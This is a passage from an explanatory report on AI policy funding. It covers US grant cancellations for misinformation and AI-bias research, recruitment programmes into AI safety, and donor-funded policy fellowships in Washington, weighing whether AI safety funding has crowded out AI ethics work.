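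Political pressure on research into present-day harms began before Donald Trump returned to office. In October 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, released a report identifying 3,483 NSF grants that he said promoted diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) or "neo-Marxist perspectives", according to Education Week (2025). His committee's search terms included "biased", according to NCSA's *In War Against DEI in Science, Researchers See Collateral Damage*, so a computer scientist could be flagged for writing about a biased algorithm. The largest grant in the report, for more than $29 million, paid for a supercomputing centre that AI researchers use.

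On the day he took office in January 2025, Trump signed an order accusing the government of censoring Americans under the guise of fighting misinformation. In February, the National Science Foundation (NSF) reviewed its grants for words connected with diversity, equity and inclusion. Officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting team, arrived at the agency on 14 April. Four days later, NSF's director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, issued new priorities, and the agency began cancelling grants.

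DOGE counted 402 cancelled National Science Foundation (NSF) grants and $233 million in savings. Nextgov/FCW obtained a spreadsheet listing about 430 grants worth $328 million, which it described in *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education*. DOGE may have left out money that universities had already spent, which would explain part of the difference. Several people told Nextgov/FCW that DOGE was driving the cancellations. One source said "it's as though the foundation has been hijacked," using the word that AI ethicists had used about extinction talk in 2023.

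NSF cancelled a further 701 grants on 25 April (Doyle, 2025, *National Science Foundation accelerates purge of research grants*). By 21 May, its official list of terminated grants had 1,752 grants worth $1.4 billion (COSSA, 2025, *NSF Releases List of Terminated Grants*). Programmes in science and mathematics education accounted for 839 of those grants and $888 million of the total.

NSF (2025) said the cancelled grants included ones on DEI, environmental justice and misinformation. It said it would not support research to combat misinformation that could be used to infringe Americans' right to free speech. AI remained a priority for the administration. Democracy Forward (2025), a legal group, complained in a lawsuit that NSF had given researchers no warning and only a stock explanation, that their grants "no longer effectuate the program goals or agency priorities". NSF refused to hear appeals.

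Some researchers had to guess why they had lost their grants. Casey Fiesler, who studies technology ethics at the University of Colorado, had a grant for teaching people about AI that was ended more than a year early. She suspected the reason was the word "misinformation" in her summary, according to The New York Times' *National Science Foundation Terminates Hundreds of Active Research Awards* (2025). *Trump Administration Cancels Scores of Grants to Study Online Misinformation* (Myers, 2025) describes a cancelled project at the Rochester Institute of Technology to build a detector for AI-generated videos and photographs. Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press found another cancelled project, on AI bias in medical information. He also interviewed a biologist who had lost a grant to study garden bird feeders. Her summary used the word "diversity" only about birds, although the project also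 tried to involve more disabled people and people of colour.

Courts restored some of the money. On 23 June 2025 a federal judge in California ordered NSF to reinstate University of California researchers' grants that it had ended by form letter, and the agency restored 114. By 29 August the independent database Grant Witness listed 1,552 cancelled NSF grants, according to Physics Today's *A crowdsourced database tracks US science grant cancellations*. The fall from 1,752 may partly reflect NSF's own mistakes as well as the court rulings, since Grant Witness found that the official list included more than 90 grants that had already reached their end date.

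In September 2025 another judge declined to halt cuts to more than 1,600 grants worth over $1 billion (Lakhani, 2025, *Judge allows Trump to cut more than $1bn*). In April 2026 NSF suspended 18 grants at Berkeley, claiming that researchers hadn't properly disclosed foreign funding, and in May it cancelled a grant that seemed to concern diversity. Two of the Berkeley grants were among those the California court had restored (Ross, 2026, *New Grant Disruptions at NSF*). *NSF grant data update* (Scott, 2026) put the unspent money in NSF grants still cancelled in June 2026 at $762 million.

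### How many of the grants concerned AI's harms?

NSF didn't sort its list by subject, so any answer is an estimate. The best count covers misinformation. In *Misinformation Research at the National Science Foundation*, the sociologist William Sims Bainbridge (2025) found the word "misinformation" in 263 of the agency's grant summaries and "disinformation" in 73. Since 22 contained both, the total is 314 grants. NSF had cancelled 68 of them, or about 22%. Most of the others had already finished, so the agency had cancelled a much larger share of the grants that were still active.

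Those 68 grants were just under 4 per cent of the official list. Some probably had little to do with AI, because people spread falsehoods on social media long before chatbots existed, and a summary can mention misinformation in passing.

Grants on AI bias are harder to count. A keyword search works poorly because scientists also use "bias" for statistical errors, a problem Grant Witness notes in its data on health grants. Counting grants by the department that awarded them gives a rough upper limit instead. An early snapshot in Grant Witness' *NSF Summary* covered 1,043 cancelled grants, of which 85, or 8 per cent, came from computer science. If that share held for all 1,752, NSF cancelled about 143 computer science grants. Even if every one of them concerned AI bias or deepfakes and none was among Bainbridge's 68, the total would be 211 grants, or 12 per cent of the list.

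That is very likely too high, because computer scientists also lost grants on unrelated subjects, and some grants would fall into both groups. But it could also leave out a few studies of AI bias that NSF funded through education or social science. A range of about 70 to 200 grants seems reasonable if it includes misinformation research that doesn't involve AI. The number that dealt specifically with harms from AI could be lower.

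The money can be estimated in the same way. COSSA's figures, excluding education, give 913 grants worth about $500 million, or roughly $550,000 each. At that average, 70 to 200 grants would total between $39 million and $110 million. Researchers had already spent part of this, so if half was left, they lost between $19 million and $55 million. The lower figure is close to the total NSF and Amazon set aside for Fairness in AI, and the higher one is more than half of what Humanity AI plans to spend in an average year.

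Lists of cancelled grants understate the loss because they leave out projects that were never funded, such as a deepfake project that a researcher wanted to start in 2026. NSF now sends back proposals that don't match its priorities, sometimes after outside experts have reviewed them, and Ross reported in May 2026 that new grants had "slowed to a trickle".

### The American institute drops "safety"

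The United States set up an AI Safety Institute soon after Britain did. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, and in 2024 Congress allowed it up to $10 million. Britain's institute had about nine times as much in 2025–26.

Under Trump, both fields lost official support at NIST. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST's AI Safety Institute had sent its outside partners a new agreement that dropped the terms "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" and asked them to help reduce "ideological bias". In June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to study demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, a focus it kept into 2026. In July 2025 the White House also told NIST to remove references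 to misinformation and DEI from its voluntary guidance on managing AI risks, which many companies use.

Research on bias fared worse under these changes than research on catastrophic risk. A researcher who studies whether AI models can help someone make a biological weapon can describe the project as national security work, which is harder to do for a study of whether hiring software discriminates against Black applicants. The administration had also made bias a suspect subject.

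### Who caused the losses?

In the United States, the people responsible for the cancellations are fairly easy to identify. Cruz's report listed targets, and slightly more than half of the cancelled NSF grants were on the list. Trump set the policy on misinformation, DOGE apparently pushed for mass cancellations, and Panchanathan signed the new priorities. All of them gave reasons to do with free speech, diversity programmes or waste, and the breadth of the cuts fits those reasons better than it fits an attempt to free up money for AI safety. Together, NSF and the National Institutes of Health, the medical research agency, cancelled or froze more than 3,800 grants in 2025, with about $3 billion unspent, according to Science News' *See the alarming extent of NIH and NSF funding cuts in 2025*. The largest single medical loss was at a cancer centre.

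Elon Musk is the closest thing to a link between fear of extinction and the loss of research on present-day harms. He was an early AI safety donor, signed the 2023 pause letter, and was the public face of DOGE when the cancellations began. But by 2025 he was also a loud opponent of diversity programmes and of efforts to police misinformation, and NSF cut research on those subjects. There is no evidence that the money went to AI safety. NSF also cancelled work on election security and on protecting physical systems from cyberattack, which someone worried about dangerous AI would presumably have kept.

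The government would very probably have made these cuts even if nobody had worried about extinction, so they don't count as displacement, however much damage they did.

The British case is less clear. Concern about extreme risks helped to create the institute, and Hogarth had warned of a race towards "God-like AI" in a newspaper essay shortly before he took charge of the taskforce in 2023. Sunak's government still put bias in the institute's remit, although a critic could reasonably say that Hogarth was never likely to make it a priority. Researchers on bias gained a possible source of support that would probably not have existed without the alarm about advanced AI, but they lost it fifteen months later.

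Meyer blamed American politics for the loss. In the week of Kyle's speech, Britain and the United States had both refused to sign a declaration at the AI summit in Paris, and many people thought its language about inclusive AI was one reason for the American refusal. The British government gave other reasons for its refusal, including a lack of "practical clarity" about global governance. The timing suggests a link, but no published document shows that Kyle dropped bias to please the American government.

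Security was at least as important. In July 2025 Kyle proposed that the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, also shift its focus to "national security, defence and sovereign capability", according to a minister's answer in Lloyd (2025), *Alan Turing Institute*. The minister was replying to a member of the House of Lords who had asked how the government would protect the institute's other AI research from its new cyber-defence programme. Researchers on fairness and on long-term alignment could both lose money to defence, although alignment researchers can also apply to the AI Security Institute, whose budget has since grown by £120 million.

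## How are students recruited into each field?

AI safety recruits many of its students through university clubs, short courses and research programmes that donors fund to fill jobs in the field. AI ethics depends more on ordinary degrees, doctorates and research posts, and its best-known special programmes try to change what all computer science students learn. The route into AI safety is faster and has recently become very well funded. Thin evidence suggests that most of its recruits would otherwise have gone into technology, science or another charitable cause, but AI ethics has so few institutes that losing even a small share of these recruits could matter.

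### From a free dinner to a job

University groups recruit students into AI safety through short talks and introductory courses, which typically take about seven weeks. When organisers from 13 groups compared their methods, they rated mass emails as one of the best ways to advertise and strongly recommended good food. They preferred course application forms that take at least 15 minutes, because a little effort discourages people who would drop out. By nine votes to two, they also favoured accepting fewer than half of the applicants. Students often don't do the reading at home, so many organisers hand out printed articles and have everyone read them during the session.

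Her next step might be the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, or SPAR, which pairs beginners with experienced researchers for three months. It is remote and usually takes 5 to 20 hours a week, so she could do it alongside her degree. She wouldn't need research experience. In spring 2026 SPAR offered more than 130 projects, with mentors from organisations such as Google DeepMind, the RAND Corporation and Britain's AI Security Institute.

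After that she could apply to MATS, a full-time, 12-week programme based mainly in Berkeley and London. In summer 2026 it gave each fellow $15,000, a $12,000 computing budget, and free housing, meals and travel. In summer 2027 it will raise the pay to $19,200 and the computing budget to $24,000. About three-quarters of fellows continue for another six to twelve months with full funding.

MATS reports that about 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 programme and about 120 received offers. It first used a language model to remove applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard. It then used scores for research, technical and personal skills to narrow the rest to about 600, and mentors chose among those. Students more interested in policy can apply to the Centre for the Governance of AI, which had a record 74 people on its three-month fellowships in 2025, according to its *Annual Report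 2025*. Other fellowships place people directly in government offices.

| Programme | Length | Applicants | Places | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAR, latest 2026 round | Three months, part-time | 6,000 | Over 500 expected | No figure |
| MATS, summer 2026 | 12 weeks, full-time | About 2,200 | About 120 | $15,000, plus living costs |
| GovAI fellowships, 2025 | Three months, full-time | No figure | 74 | No figure |

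MATS reports that 75 per cent of the people who finished before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. The programme takes only one applicant in eighteen, so many of the people it chooses would have found such jobs anyway. MATS surveyed its former fellows in 2025 and got 123 replies. It warns that successful people were more likely to answer, and treats the results as an upper limit on what the programme achieves.

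SPAR and the student groups have a lower success rate, as expected of programmes that accept beginners. Kairos, the nonprofit that runs SPAR and supports the groups, found about 80 former participants in full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations. Its staff had an AI agent search for every past participant and checked each match by hand. SPAR had 309 participants in autumn 2025 alone, so the 80 are at most about a quarter of all participants, and probably far less. Some of the others are still at university.

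### Stanford in 2023

The recruitment pipeline was much smaller in July 2023, when the Washington Post published its article on student recruitment. By then, Open Philanthropy had given Paul Edwards and Steve Luby, who co-taught Stanford's course on human extinction, more than $1.5 million to start the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. The initiative supported student research, held an annual conference and sponsored a student group.

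Open Philanthropy had also started a fellowship for students who ran AI safety or similar groups. It could pay an undergraduate leader up to $80,000 a year, plus $14,500 towards health insurance, and cover up to $100,000 of the group's annual expenses. In about eighteen months, groups had appeared on about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe, including Harvard, MIT and Columbia. The article also put Open Philanthropy's spending on its talent pipeline at nearly half a billion dollars. But that figure included think tanks, research grants and YouTube channels, so the amount that reached students must have been far smaller.

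At Stanford, a student named Gabriel Mukobi founded a group in summer 2022 and published his plan for it. He drew the plan as a tree, with a broad group of students as the soil and the most promising of them rising through the trunk. He wrote that because some people considered the field disreputable, the group would "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors", presumably meaning professors who didn't share its concerns. That September he emailed students about a seminar that counted for course credit, and mentioned free bubble tea. The email brought up human extinction but not effective altruism or longtermism, the ideas that had led Mukobi himself to the subject. By the following July, 100 students had completed the group's discussion courses.

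The plan to avoid professors is the most troubling part of the story, because professors were best able to find mistakes in what the students were reading. Edwards noticed a similar problem in the online forums where much of the field's work appears. Writers did revise their posts after reading comments, but experts had not vetted the ideas, and he described "a kind of alternate universe" that cut out the academic world. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes the point in a more balanced way. It says that building a separate intellectual ecosystem freed the field from academia's baggage but perhaps also lost it some of academia's strengths.

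By the time the article appeared, a postdoctoral researcher was due to teach a regular course on alignment in Stanford's computer science department. The organisers from 13 groups later agreed that most large groups were doing too little to reach professors. They also thought that advertising should openly mention catastrophic risk, but disagreed about how far to separate themselves from effective altruism.

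### The handover to Kairos

Open Philanthropy closed its programme for university groups in July 2025 and passed most of the funding for AI safety groups to Kairos, which was about a year old. Open Philanthropy said it still considered the groups' work "extremely impactful", but thought a specialist organisation could give student leaders more active help.

Kairos replaced the old fellowship with one called Pathfinder. Each group gets $500 at first, then more based on a budget its leaders draw up with an experienced organiser. The leaders usually use a card with a spending limit, so the money no longer goes through their own bank accounts. Kairos said it would fund groups at about the same level as before, but it offered personal stipends only to selected graduate students. Undergraduates could therefore no longer expect the kind of salary for running a club that the Post described.

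The number of groups kept growing. In autumn 2025 Kairos had 65 Pathfinder fellows at 51 universities in 11 countries, and by 2026 it was supporting more than 100 organisers at a time. Even so, only 37 of the top 100 American universities had a group when the AI Safety Seeding Initiative began in July 2026. The initiative, funded by Kairos, looks for students who could start a group but haven't thought of doing so. Its priority list includes Duke, Williams and two historically Black institutions, Howard and Spelman. Its founders ask supporters to refer any sharp student they know, even one who seems unlikely to agree. They are also considering running some of a new group's activities themselves until its leader can run them.

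Coefficient Giving has since promised Kairos $50 million over two years. That is $25 million a year, a quarter of Humanity AI's average annual budget for all five of its subjects. Kairos had three employees in January 2026, now has 12 and wants 18 by the end of the year. It plans more workshops, an incubator for new organisations and a shared database of promising people, which those people can view, correct or leave.

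Kairos is also changing whom it looks for. In April its staff argued that the field now lacked "generalists", such as managers and organisers, more than researchers. This could bring AI safety into closer competition with AI ethics, because organisations such as AI Now and Data & Society would also want graduates who understand both technology and public policy.

### What Ahmed and her colleagues found

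Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the politics of technology, began researching this recruitment system with four colleagues at Princeton in 2022. Their paper, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), opens with an imaginary undergraduate interested in the ethical consequences of the technology she is learning to build. She joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence* and follows debates on online forums. She then takes a job at a technology company building language models, and eventually realises that the community that shaped her choices is also influencing governments.

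The researchers treated AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group that shares both values and ways of deciding what is true. They examined how it produces ideas and attracts people through career advice and web forums, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that these activities reinforce one another. For example, a newcomer might read a forecast on a forum, choose a career because of it, and later write research that other newcomers read. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, describes the study as an ethnography and highlights its finding that members rely heavily on trust and reputation. If members trust the same few sources, they may all make the same mistake.

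Ahmed described in more detail who joins the AI safety field in a podcast interview, Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*. She and her colleagues started by looking at projects supported by FTX's fund. Many of the people attracted to the field had studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, and some came from philosophy or physics. They often read the same few books. She called most of the people she had interviewed "very earnest", and many seemed to want a place to discuss their worries without being mocked. Not all of them considered themselves effective altruists.

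Ahmed also said that the careers website 80,000 Hours early on told recruits that everybody was working on AI ethics and nobody on the risk of extinction, so a person could do more good by working on extinction risk. This matters for the hijacking charge because recruiters were comparing the two fields directly, and a student already considering AI ethics could well have been persuaded. Ahmed thinks the argument is now out of date because AI safety has so much money. In a later interview, UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she said the view of AI that centres on superhuman machines was receiving far more funding than work on everyday harms.

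The study explains well how the community holds together and how a person might gradually adopt its beliefs. It can't show how often people do adopt them, because it doesn't follow a sample of students over time or compare recruits with people who attended one meeting and left. The researchers also chose not to examine AI ethics and other parallel communities in depth. Those communities also have favourite books, conferences and trusted advisers, so some of what the study describes may be common to any young field.

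### The organisers' case

People who run these programmes think they offer students a choice that universities mostly don't. According to the Seeding Initiative, a 2023 survey of people working on catastrophic risks found that university groups were the most common influence on their careers. The initiative's founders say some talented students go from vague interest to a full-time job in six to twelve months. They say many others never start because leading a new group takes a lot of time and becoming "the AI safety person" on campus without help is frightening.

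Speed matters to them because they think dangerous AI may arrive soon. When Kairos started in 2024, its staff worried that students would take one to three years to become useful, and considered redirecting much of their work. They now estimate five to nine months for the most promising participants, partly because people are taking bigger risks, such as dropping out of university or leaving well-paid jobs. Kairos presents this as good news, but a student who leaves a degree because of a forecast will suffer much of the harm if the forecast is wrong.

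Organisers also deny having to manufacture interest. Applications to SPAR rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months, and many applicants said that recent events, including the release of Claude Mythos, had prompted them to apply. In 2023, Mukobi told the Post he understood why some people found the movement cultish. The Global Challenges Project, which offered students all-expenses-paid three-day workshops, told website visitors they were right to be sceptical.

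Free food and paid workshops are a weak basis for complaint on their own, since banks and consulting firms have recruited students that way for decades. The donors' influence on what students learn is a more serious concern. Students know when they are hearing from a bank, but in a university seminar they may assume that professors chose the reading list. Telling students who pays for a group and who wrote its course would address much of this concern.

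### Routes into AI ethics

Ahmed's own career is a fair example of how people come to study the harms AI does today, although she doesn't call her work AI ethics. She took a doctorate in information studies at Berkeley, held positions at AI Now, Princeton and the Citizen Lab, and then became a postdoctoral researcher at UCLA. There she planned an undergraduate course on how AI affects people in different parts of the world, as part of a series on data and justice. Most of these steps were at universities, and no single organisation was responsible for moving her from one to the next.

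Foundations have tried to add more of those steps. New America, a Washington think tank, launched the Public Interest Technology University Network in 2019 with 21 universities and support from the Ford and Hewlett foundations. The network now has more than 60 members and gives grants for new courses and for projects in which students work with public agencies or charities. Public-interest technology is a broad term that includes building a better website for a benefits office and checking whether the office's software treats people fairly.

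Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, started a programme in 2018 to put ethics into undergraduate computer science courses. Mozilla, Omidyar Network, Craig Newmark Philanthropies and Schmidt Futures together offered up to $3.5 million for it. Mozilla later extended the programme to Kenya and India. Eric Schmidt, who backed Schmidt Futures, also funds AI safety research, so at least one rich donor has supported training in both fields.

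The $3.5 million is one-fourteenth of what Kairos will receive, but it was a start-up budget eight years ago and is a poor guide to what such programmes spend in 2026. The two kinds of programme also have different aims. A lesson on biased data in a compulsory programming course may reach hundreds of students, and it has worked if one of them later refuses to release a faulty product at an ordinary software company. A count of students who went on to work for AI Now would not include that person. A safety programme that costs more per student may still be better at producing specialists.

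Specialists in AI ethics mostly train in university research groups, where a professor's grants help pay for doctoral students. Each grant from the National Science Foundation's fairness programme was large enough to support several years of such work. Their training is therefore vulnerable to government cuts in a way that MATS is not. When the foundation cancelled grants on misinformation and AI bias in 2025, it removed training places as well as research. Private donors can replace some of the money, and Jaan Tallinn's Fairness Track has already supported one university lab, at Cornell.

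Independent institutes provide another route into AI ethics. Data & Society began hosting fellows in 2014 and has brought in journalists and lawyers as well as academics. It and AI Now both won new foundation grants in 2026, so they can probably keep offering posts to young researchers. But even when money is available, new researchers take longer to enter AI ethics than AI safety. A student who decides in 2026 to do a doctorate on discrimination in hiring software may not finish until 2031 or later. By then, a classmate who went through MATS could have been working in AI safety for four years.

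### How large are the two fields?

In September 2025, a researcher estimated that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, 600 on technical research and 500 on subjects such as policy and advocacy. The same researcher had estimated 400 in 2022. The figures are rough because the researcher searched for organisations and guessed how many people at each worked on safety.

A researcher at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence objected that the count was too high for broad organisations like his own. It included all 25 of the centre's staff, when perhaps a quarter worked on risks from very advanced AI. It also included 15 people each at the Ada Lovelace Institute and AI Now, which mainly study present-day harms. Apart Research, a safety organisation, appeared twice, once with 10 workers and once with 40. Removing the smaller Apart entry, both institutes and three-quarters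 of the Cambridge centre would lower the total by about 60. Also removing the European AI Office, because it enforces rules on many kinds of risk, would bring the total close to 1,000.

Other readers thought the count was too low. It missed academics who study AI safety but don't belong to an organisation that uses the term, and one academic expected such omissions to outweigh the overcounting. It also seems to have missed many Chinese institutes. The true number in 2025 could easily have been 1,500, and it must be higher now.

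People who work on AI ethics are harder to count, because they include sociologists, civil rights lawyers and journalists who may spend only part of their time on AI. Publications give a rough comparison. In Roytburg and Miller's sample, researchers who used only safety terms slightly outnumbered those who used only ethics terms. By this measure, the large gap in donations has not produced an equally large gap in the number of people publishing, though publications would lag behind the growth of SPAR and MATS.

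MATS accounts for a large share of the safety field. When it advertised its summer 2026 programme, it had trained 446 people and said that about 80 per cent of them worked in AI safety or security. That is nearly 360 people, equivalent to about a third of the 2025 estimate of the field's size. The comparison is approximate because some former fellows work at AI companies that the estimate covered only in part. MATS says it had 527 alumni by mid-2026.

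### What would the recruits have done instead?

If the 2022 and 2025 estimates are right, AI safety gained about 700 workers in three years. If 5 per cent of them would otherwise have worked on present-day harms, AI ethics would have lost 35 people, more than twice the staff of AI Now. At 20 per cent, the loss would be 140. Both percentages are hypothetical. The size of the loss depends heavily on the true share, which is hard to find out.

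The little evidence on recruits' backgrounds suggests that the share is low. People with degrees in computer science, mathematics or physics can earn far more in technology or finance than at a nonprofit in either field. Before Mukobi took up AI safety, he was worried about farm animals and promoted alternatives to meat. Effective altruists used to encourage top graduates to take highly paid jobs and donate part of their salaries to causes such as malaria nets. For someone already in that movement, the realistic alternatives to AI safety were probably a well-paid career or another cause popular among effective altruists.

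Older recruits come from an even wider range of jobs. *New talent is coming to AI safety. What happens next?* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven people on the hiring side. The professionals averaged 15 years' experience in areas such as technology, law, government, healthcare and consulting. Some of their former employers may be working on fraud or unfair treatment by software, so a few of these moves could take people away from work on present-day harms. But the article describes the professionals as new to AI risk, and it cites recent job losses in government, charities and large technology companies as one reason so many were available.

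Many of them haven't found a job in the field either. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post, while other posts stayed empty for months because employers were afraid of hiring the wrong person. One applicant went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. Applying for AI safety jobs may take up time that people could have spent on AI ethics, even if they are never hired, though someone who gives up after hundreds of hours of applications can then look elsewhere.

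AI companies both compete with the pipeline for students and hire from it. The clubs in the Post's article helped students find jobs at AI start-ups, and MATS fellows can work with mentors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Ahmed mentioned salaries of perhaps $400,000 for alignment work at Anthropic. If a recruit would have joined one of these companies anyway, they have only changed jobs within the industry, and AI ethics has not lost a recruit. Critics may still object that donors who want to make AI safer are helping its developers to hire.

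There is also some evidence that the programmes change people's careers less than their organisers hope. In an early survey by MATS, 30 per cent of former fellows said they would have taken part without any stipend, which suggests they were already committed. One former fellow said the programme had brought forward a career in AI safety by more than six months and improved it somewhat. Kairos, by contrast, believes it was the main reason that a very large fraction of its 80 successful participants entered the field. It bases this on surveys before and after its programmes and on many participants' lack of contact with other safety organisations, but admits that such judgements are uncertain. Even if it is right, its evidence doesn't show what those people would have done instead.

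A few cases do look like the diversion critics describe. When organisers at the University of Buenos Aires started a group, they introduced it as a general look at the risks and effects of AI and let the course materials bring up catastrophe later. A physics professor who came to learn about reducing bias in her research found the subject much larger than she had expected and became a regular. She may have kept working on bias, but a student with the same interest and no established career could easily have changed direction. Ahmed and her colleagues open their paper with such a student.

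On some campuses the two fields share recruits. The organisers from 13 groups voted almost unanimously to work with any AI ethics club at their university, such as by advertising each other's events and inviting speakers together. They were warier of joint introductory courses, which they feared would blur their focus. That worry is sensible for a group trying to produce specialists, but separate courses make students choose early, often before they know enough about either subject to choose well.

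MATS could provide much better evidence than these examples. It turned down more than 2,000 applicants for summer 2026 and gave many of them numerical scores. Applicants who just missed the cut should be similar to those who just passed it. If MATS asked both groups a few years later where they worked, the rejected applicants' answers would show what its fellows would probably have done without it, including how many would have gone into AI ethics.

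## Have donor-funded advisers turned policy toward extinction risk?

Advisers funded by safety donors have probably pushed American policy towards the risks of the most advanced AI, but there is little sign that they pushed it away from present-day harms. Their influence is easiest to trace in limits on computer chip sales to China, which took nothing away from work on bias or fraud. Legislators have passed laws on both kinds of harm since 2023. The worst setback for supporters of rules against biased software was a delay in Europe, and the companies that lobbied for it also wanted to postpone the rules for the largest models.

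### How a funded policy fellowship works

Members of Congress have small staffs, and few of their aides know much about AI. A policy fellowship gives them an expert for free. A nonprofit selects, trains and pays the fellow, and the host, which can be a congressional office, federal agency or think tank, assigns the work.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs one of the best-known fellowships of this kind. It accepts engineers, historians, doctors and others who know a new technology well, even if they have no policy experience. For the 2027 group, Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) lists salaries of $78,000 for junior fellows, $130,000 for fellows and at least $190,000 for senior fellows. All train part-time from January to March and then approach the offices they would like to join. Most get several offers and choose one.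 Horizon makes introductions and helps with interviews, but the fellow and the office decide on the placement.

TechCongress, a similar programme, explains in its guide *How to host a fellow* that ethics rules prohibit a congressional office from sharing the cost of a fellow.

Federal agencies can borrow staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, guidance from the government's personnel office, allows loans of up to two years, which the agency can extend by two more. The agency and the lending organisation negotiate who pays. Under the guidance, agencies should not use these loans to help people change careers, and should not offer permanent jobs to the people they borrow. Horizon exists to start careers in public service, and more than 90 per cent of its former fellows have moved into full-time policy jobs. Many of them worked in Congress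 or at think tanks, where the guidance doesn't apply, but in the agencies Horizon's purpose fits awkwardly with that of the loan scheme.

House members may accept a fellow paid by an outside organisation, as long as the programme mainly educates the fellow and gives special interests no undue advantage. The *House Ethics Manual* (2022) gives the example of a scientist on a drug company's payroll, who may work for the Science Committee but not on legislation that would directly benefit the company. The Senate prohibits even the appearance of a conflict of interest, and supervisors there must report who pays the fellow and how much.

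Many fellows have not filed the forms the Senate requires. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, checked 230 Senate placements from one large science fellowship between 2008 and 2018, and reported in *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows* that only 30 per cent of those fellows had filed both required forms. The House required no such forms. Even a complete Senate form can name the fellowship programme without naming its donors. Loans of staff to agencies are also hard to track. GAO's *Personnel Mobility Program*, a report by Congress's auditors, found that the personnel office lacked complete and accurate data on them.

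These rules suit commercial sponsors better than philanthropists. POGO found that the American Nuclear Society paid a fellow $60,000 in a year when he worked on a Senate energy bill that would probably have benefited its members. A donor who fears extinction doesn't make money when Congress regulates AI, so it is harder to say what would count as a benefit. It is easier if the donor also owns part of an AI company, as Dustin Moskovitz did.

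### Politico's report on Horizon

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington through Horizon. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised the findings for Fortune. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young were helping the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, to plan AI legislation, and each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licences for AI developers, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Others worked at the Defense, State and Homeland Security departments and for two congressional committees involved in AI rules.

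Politico linked the fellows to a network "pushing Washington to focus on the technology's long-term risks". Critics feared this focus would distract Congress from more immediate rules to restrain technology companies.

Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that it "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement of fellows", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative newswire. He said Horizon's founders started the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy, then set up their own organisation. In January 2022 Open Philanthropy (2022) recommended $2,869,940 for the first group of fellows, under the name Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship. Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation gave Horizon another $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices,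 secured influence*.

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, answered the critics in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He said Horizon took no policy positions, let fellows and their hosts decide what to work on, and refused money from donors who wanted particular policies. Fellows' subjects included auditing AI tools for equity, which is an AI ethics issue. One fellow had helped run the government's programme of free COVID tests and masks.

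Zwetsloot's description may be accurate and the critics may still be right about the effect, because a donor doesn't have to instruct a fellow who already shares the donor's worries. Some applicants will also have learned about AI from campus groups that the same donors fund. But a person close to Horizon told the Examiner that fellows held a wide range of opinions, and some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic claims about AI. The newspaper counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Tim Stretton of POGO told the Examiner that the arrangement was a conflict of interest. POGO has also placed fellows with congressional committees, although it publishes their pay and bars them from work that would benefit POGO.

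The senators' later actions are better evidence of the advisers' influence than the fellows' beliefs. Schumer, Heinrich, Rounds and Young published their plan for AI in May 2024. Their most prominent proposal was to raise federal spending on non-military AI research and development to at least $32 billion a year. They also discussed jobs, elections, privacy and bias, and gave only a small part of the document to long-term risks. AI Now and other groups published a rival report complaining that the senators had favoured the industry and done too little about current harms. Three of the four senators had hosted Horizon fellows, yet extinction was far from their top priority. AI ethicists lost that argument to people who wanted public money for AI and few new rules.

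### Georgetown's think tank and the chip limits

Donors also pay for think tanks, whose staff brief lawmakers and sometimes join the government. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) described several that opened that year. One, the AI Policy Institute, said it had met two dozen lawmakers within about two months of its launch. Anonymous donors in technology and finance funded it, and the founder of another group was paying for that group himself, so Open Philanthropy did not fund them all. But Open Philanthropy was the largest donor, and had already spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI.

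Open Philanthropy's biggest investment in a Washington think tank was in Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of the center's funding, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, joined the Biden White House in March 2021. He then used the 1970 Act to bring in Benjamin Buchanan, who led CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity, to help with AI policy, according to documents the newspaper obtained under freedom of information law.

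Georgetown continued to pay Buchanan's salary, but the government reimbursed the university each month, so taxpayers covered it. The donor's influence came from having funded the think tank where he and Matheny had worked.

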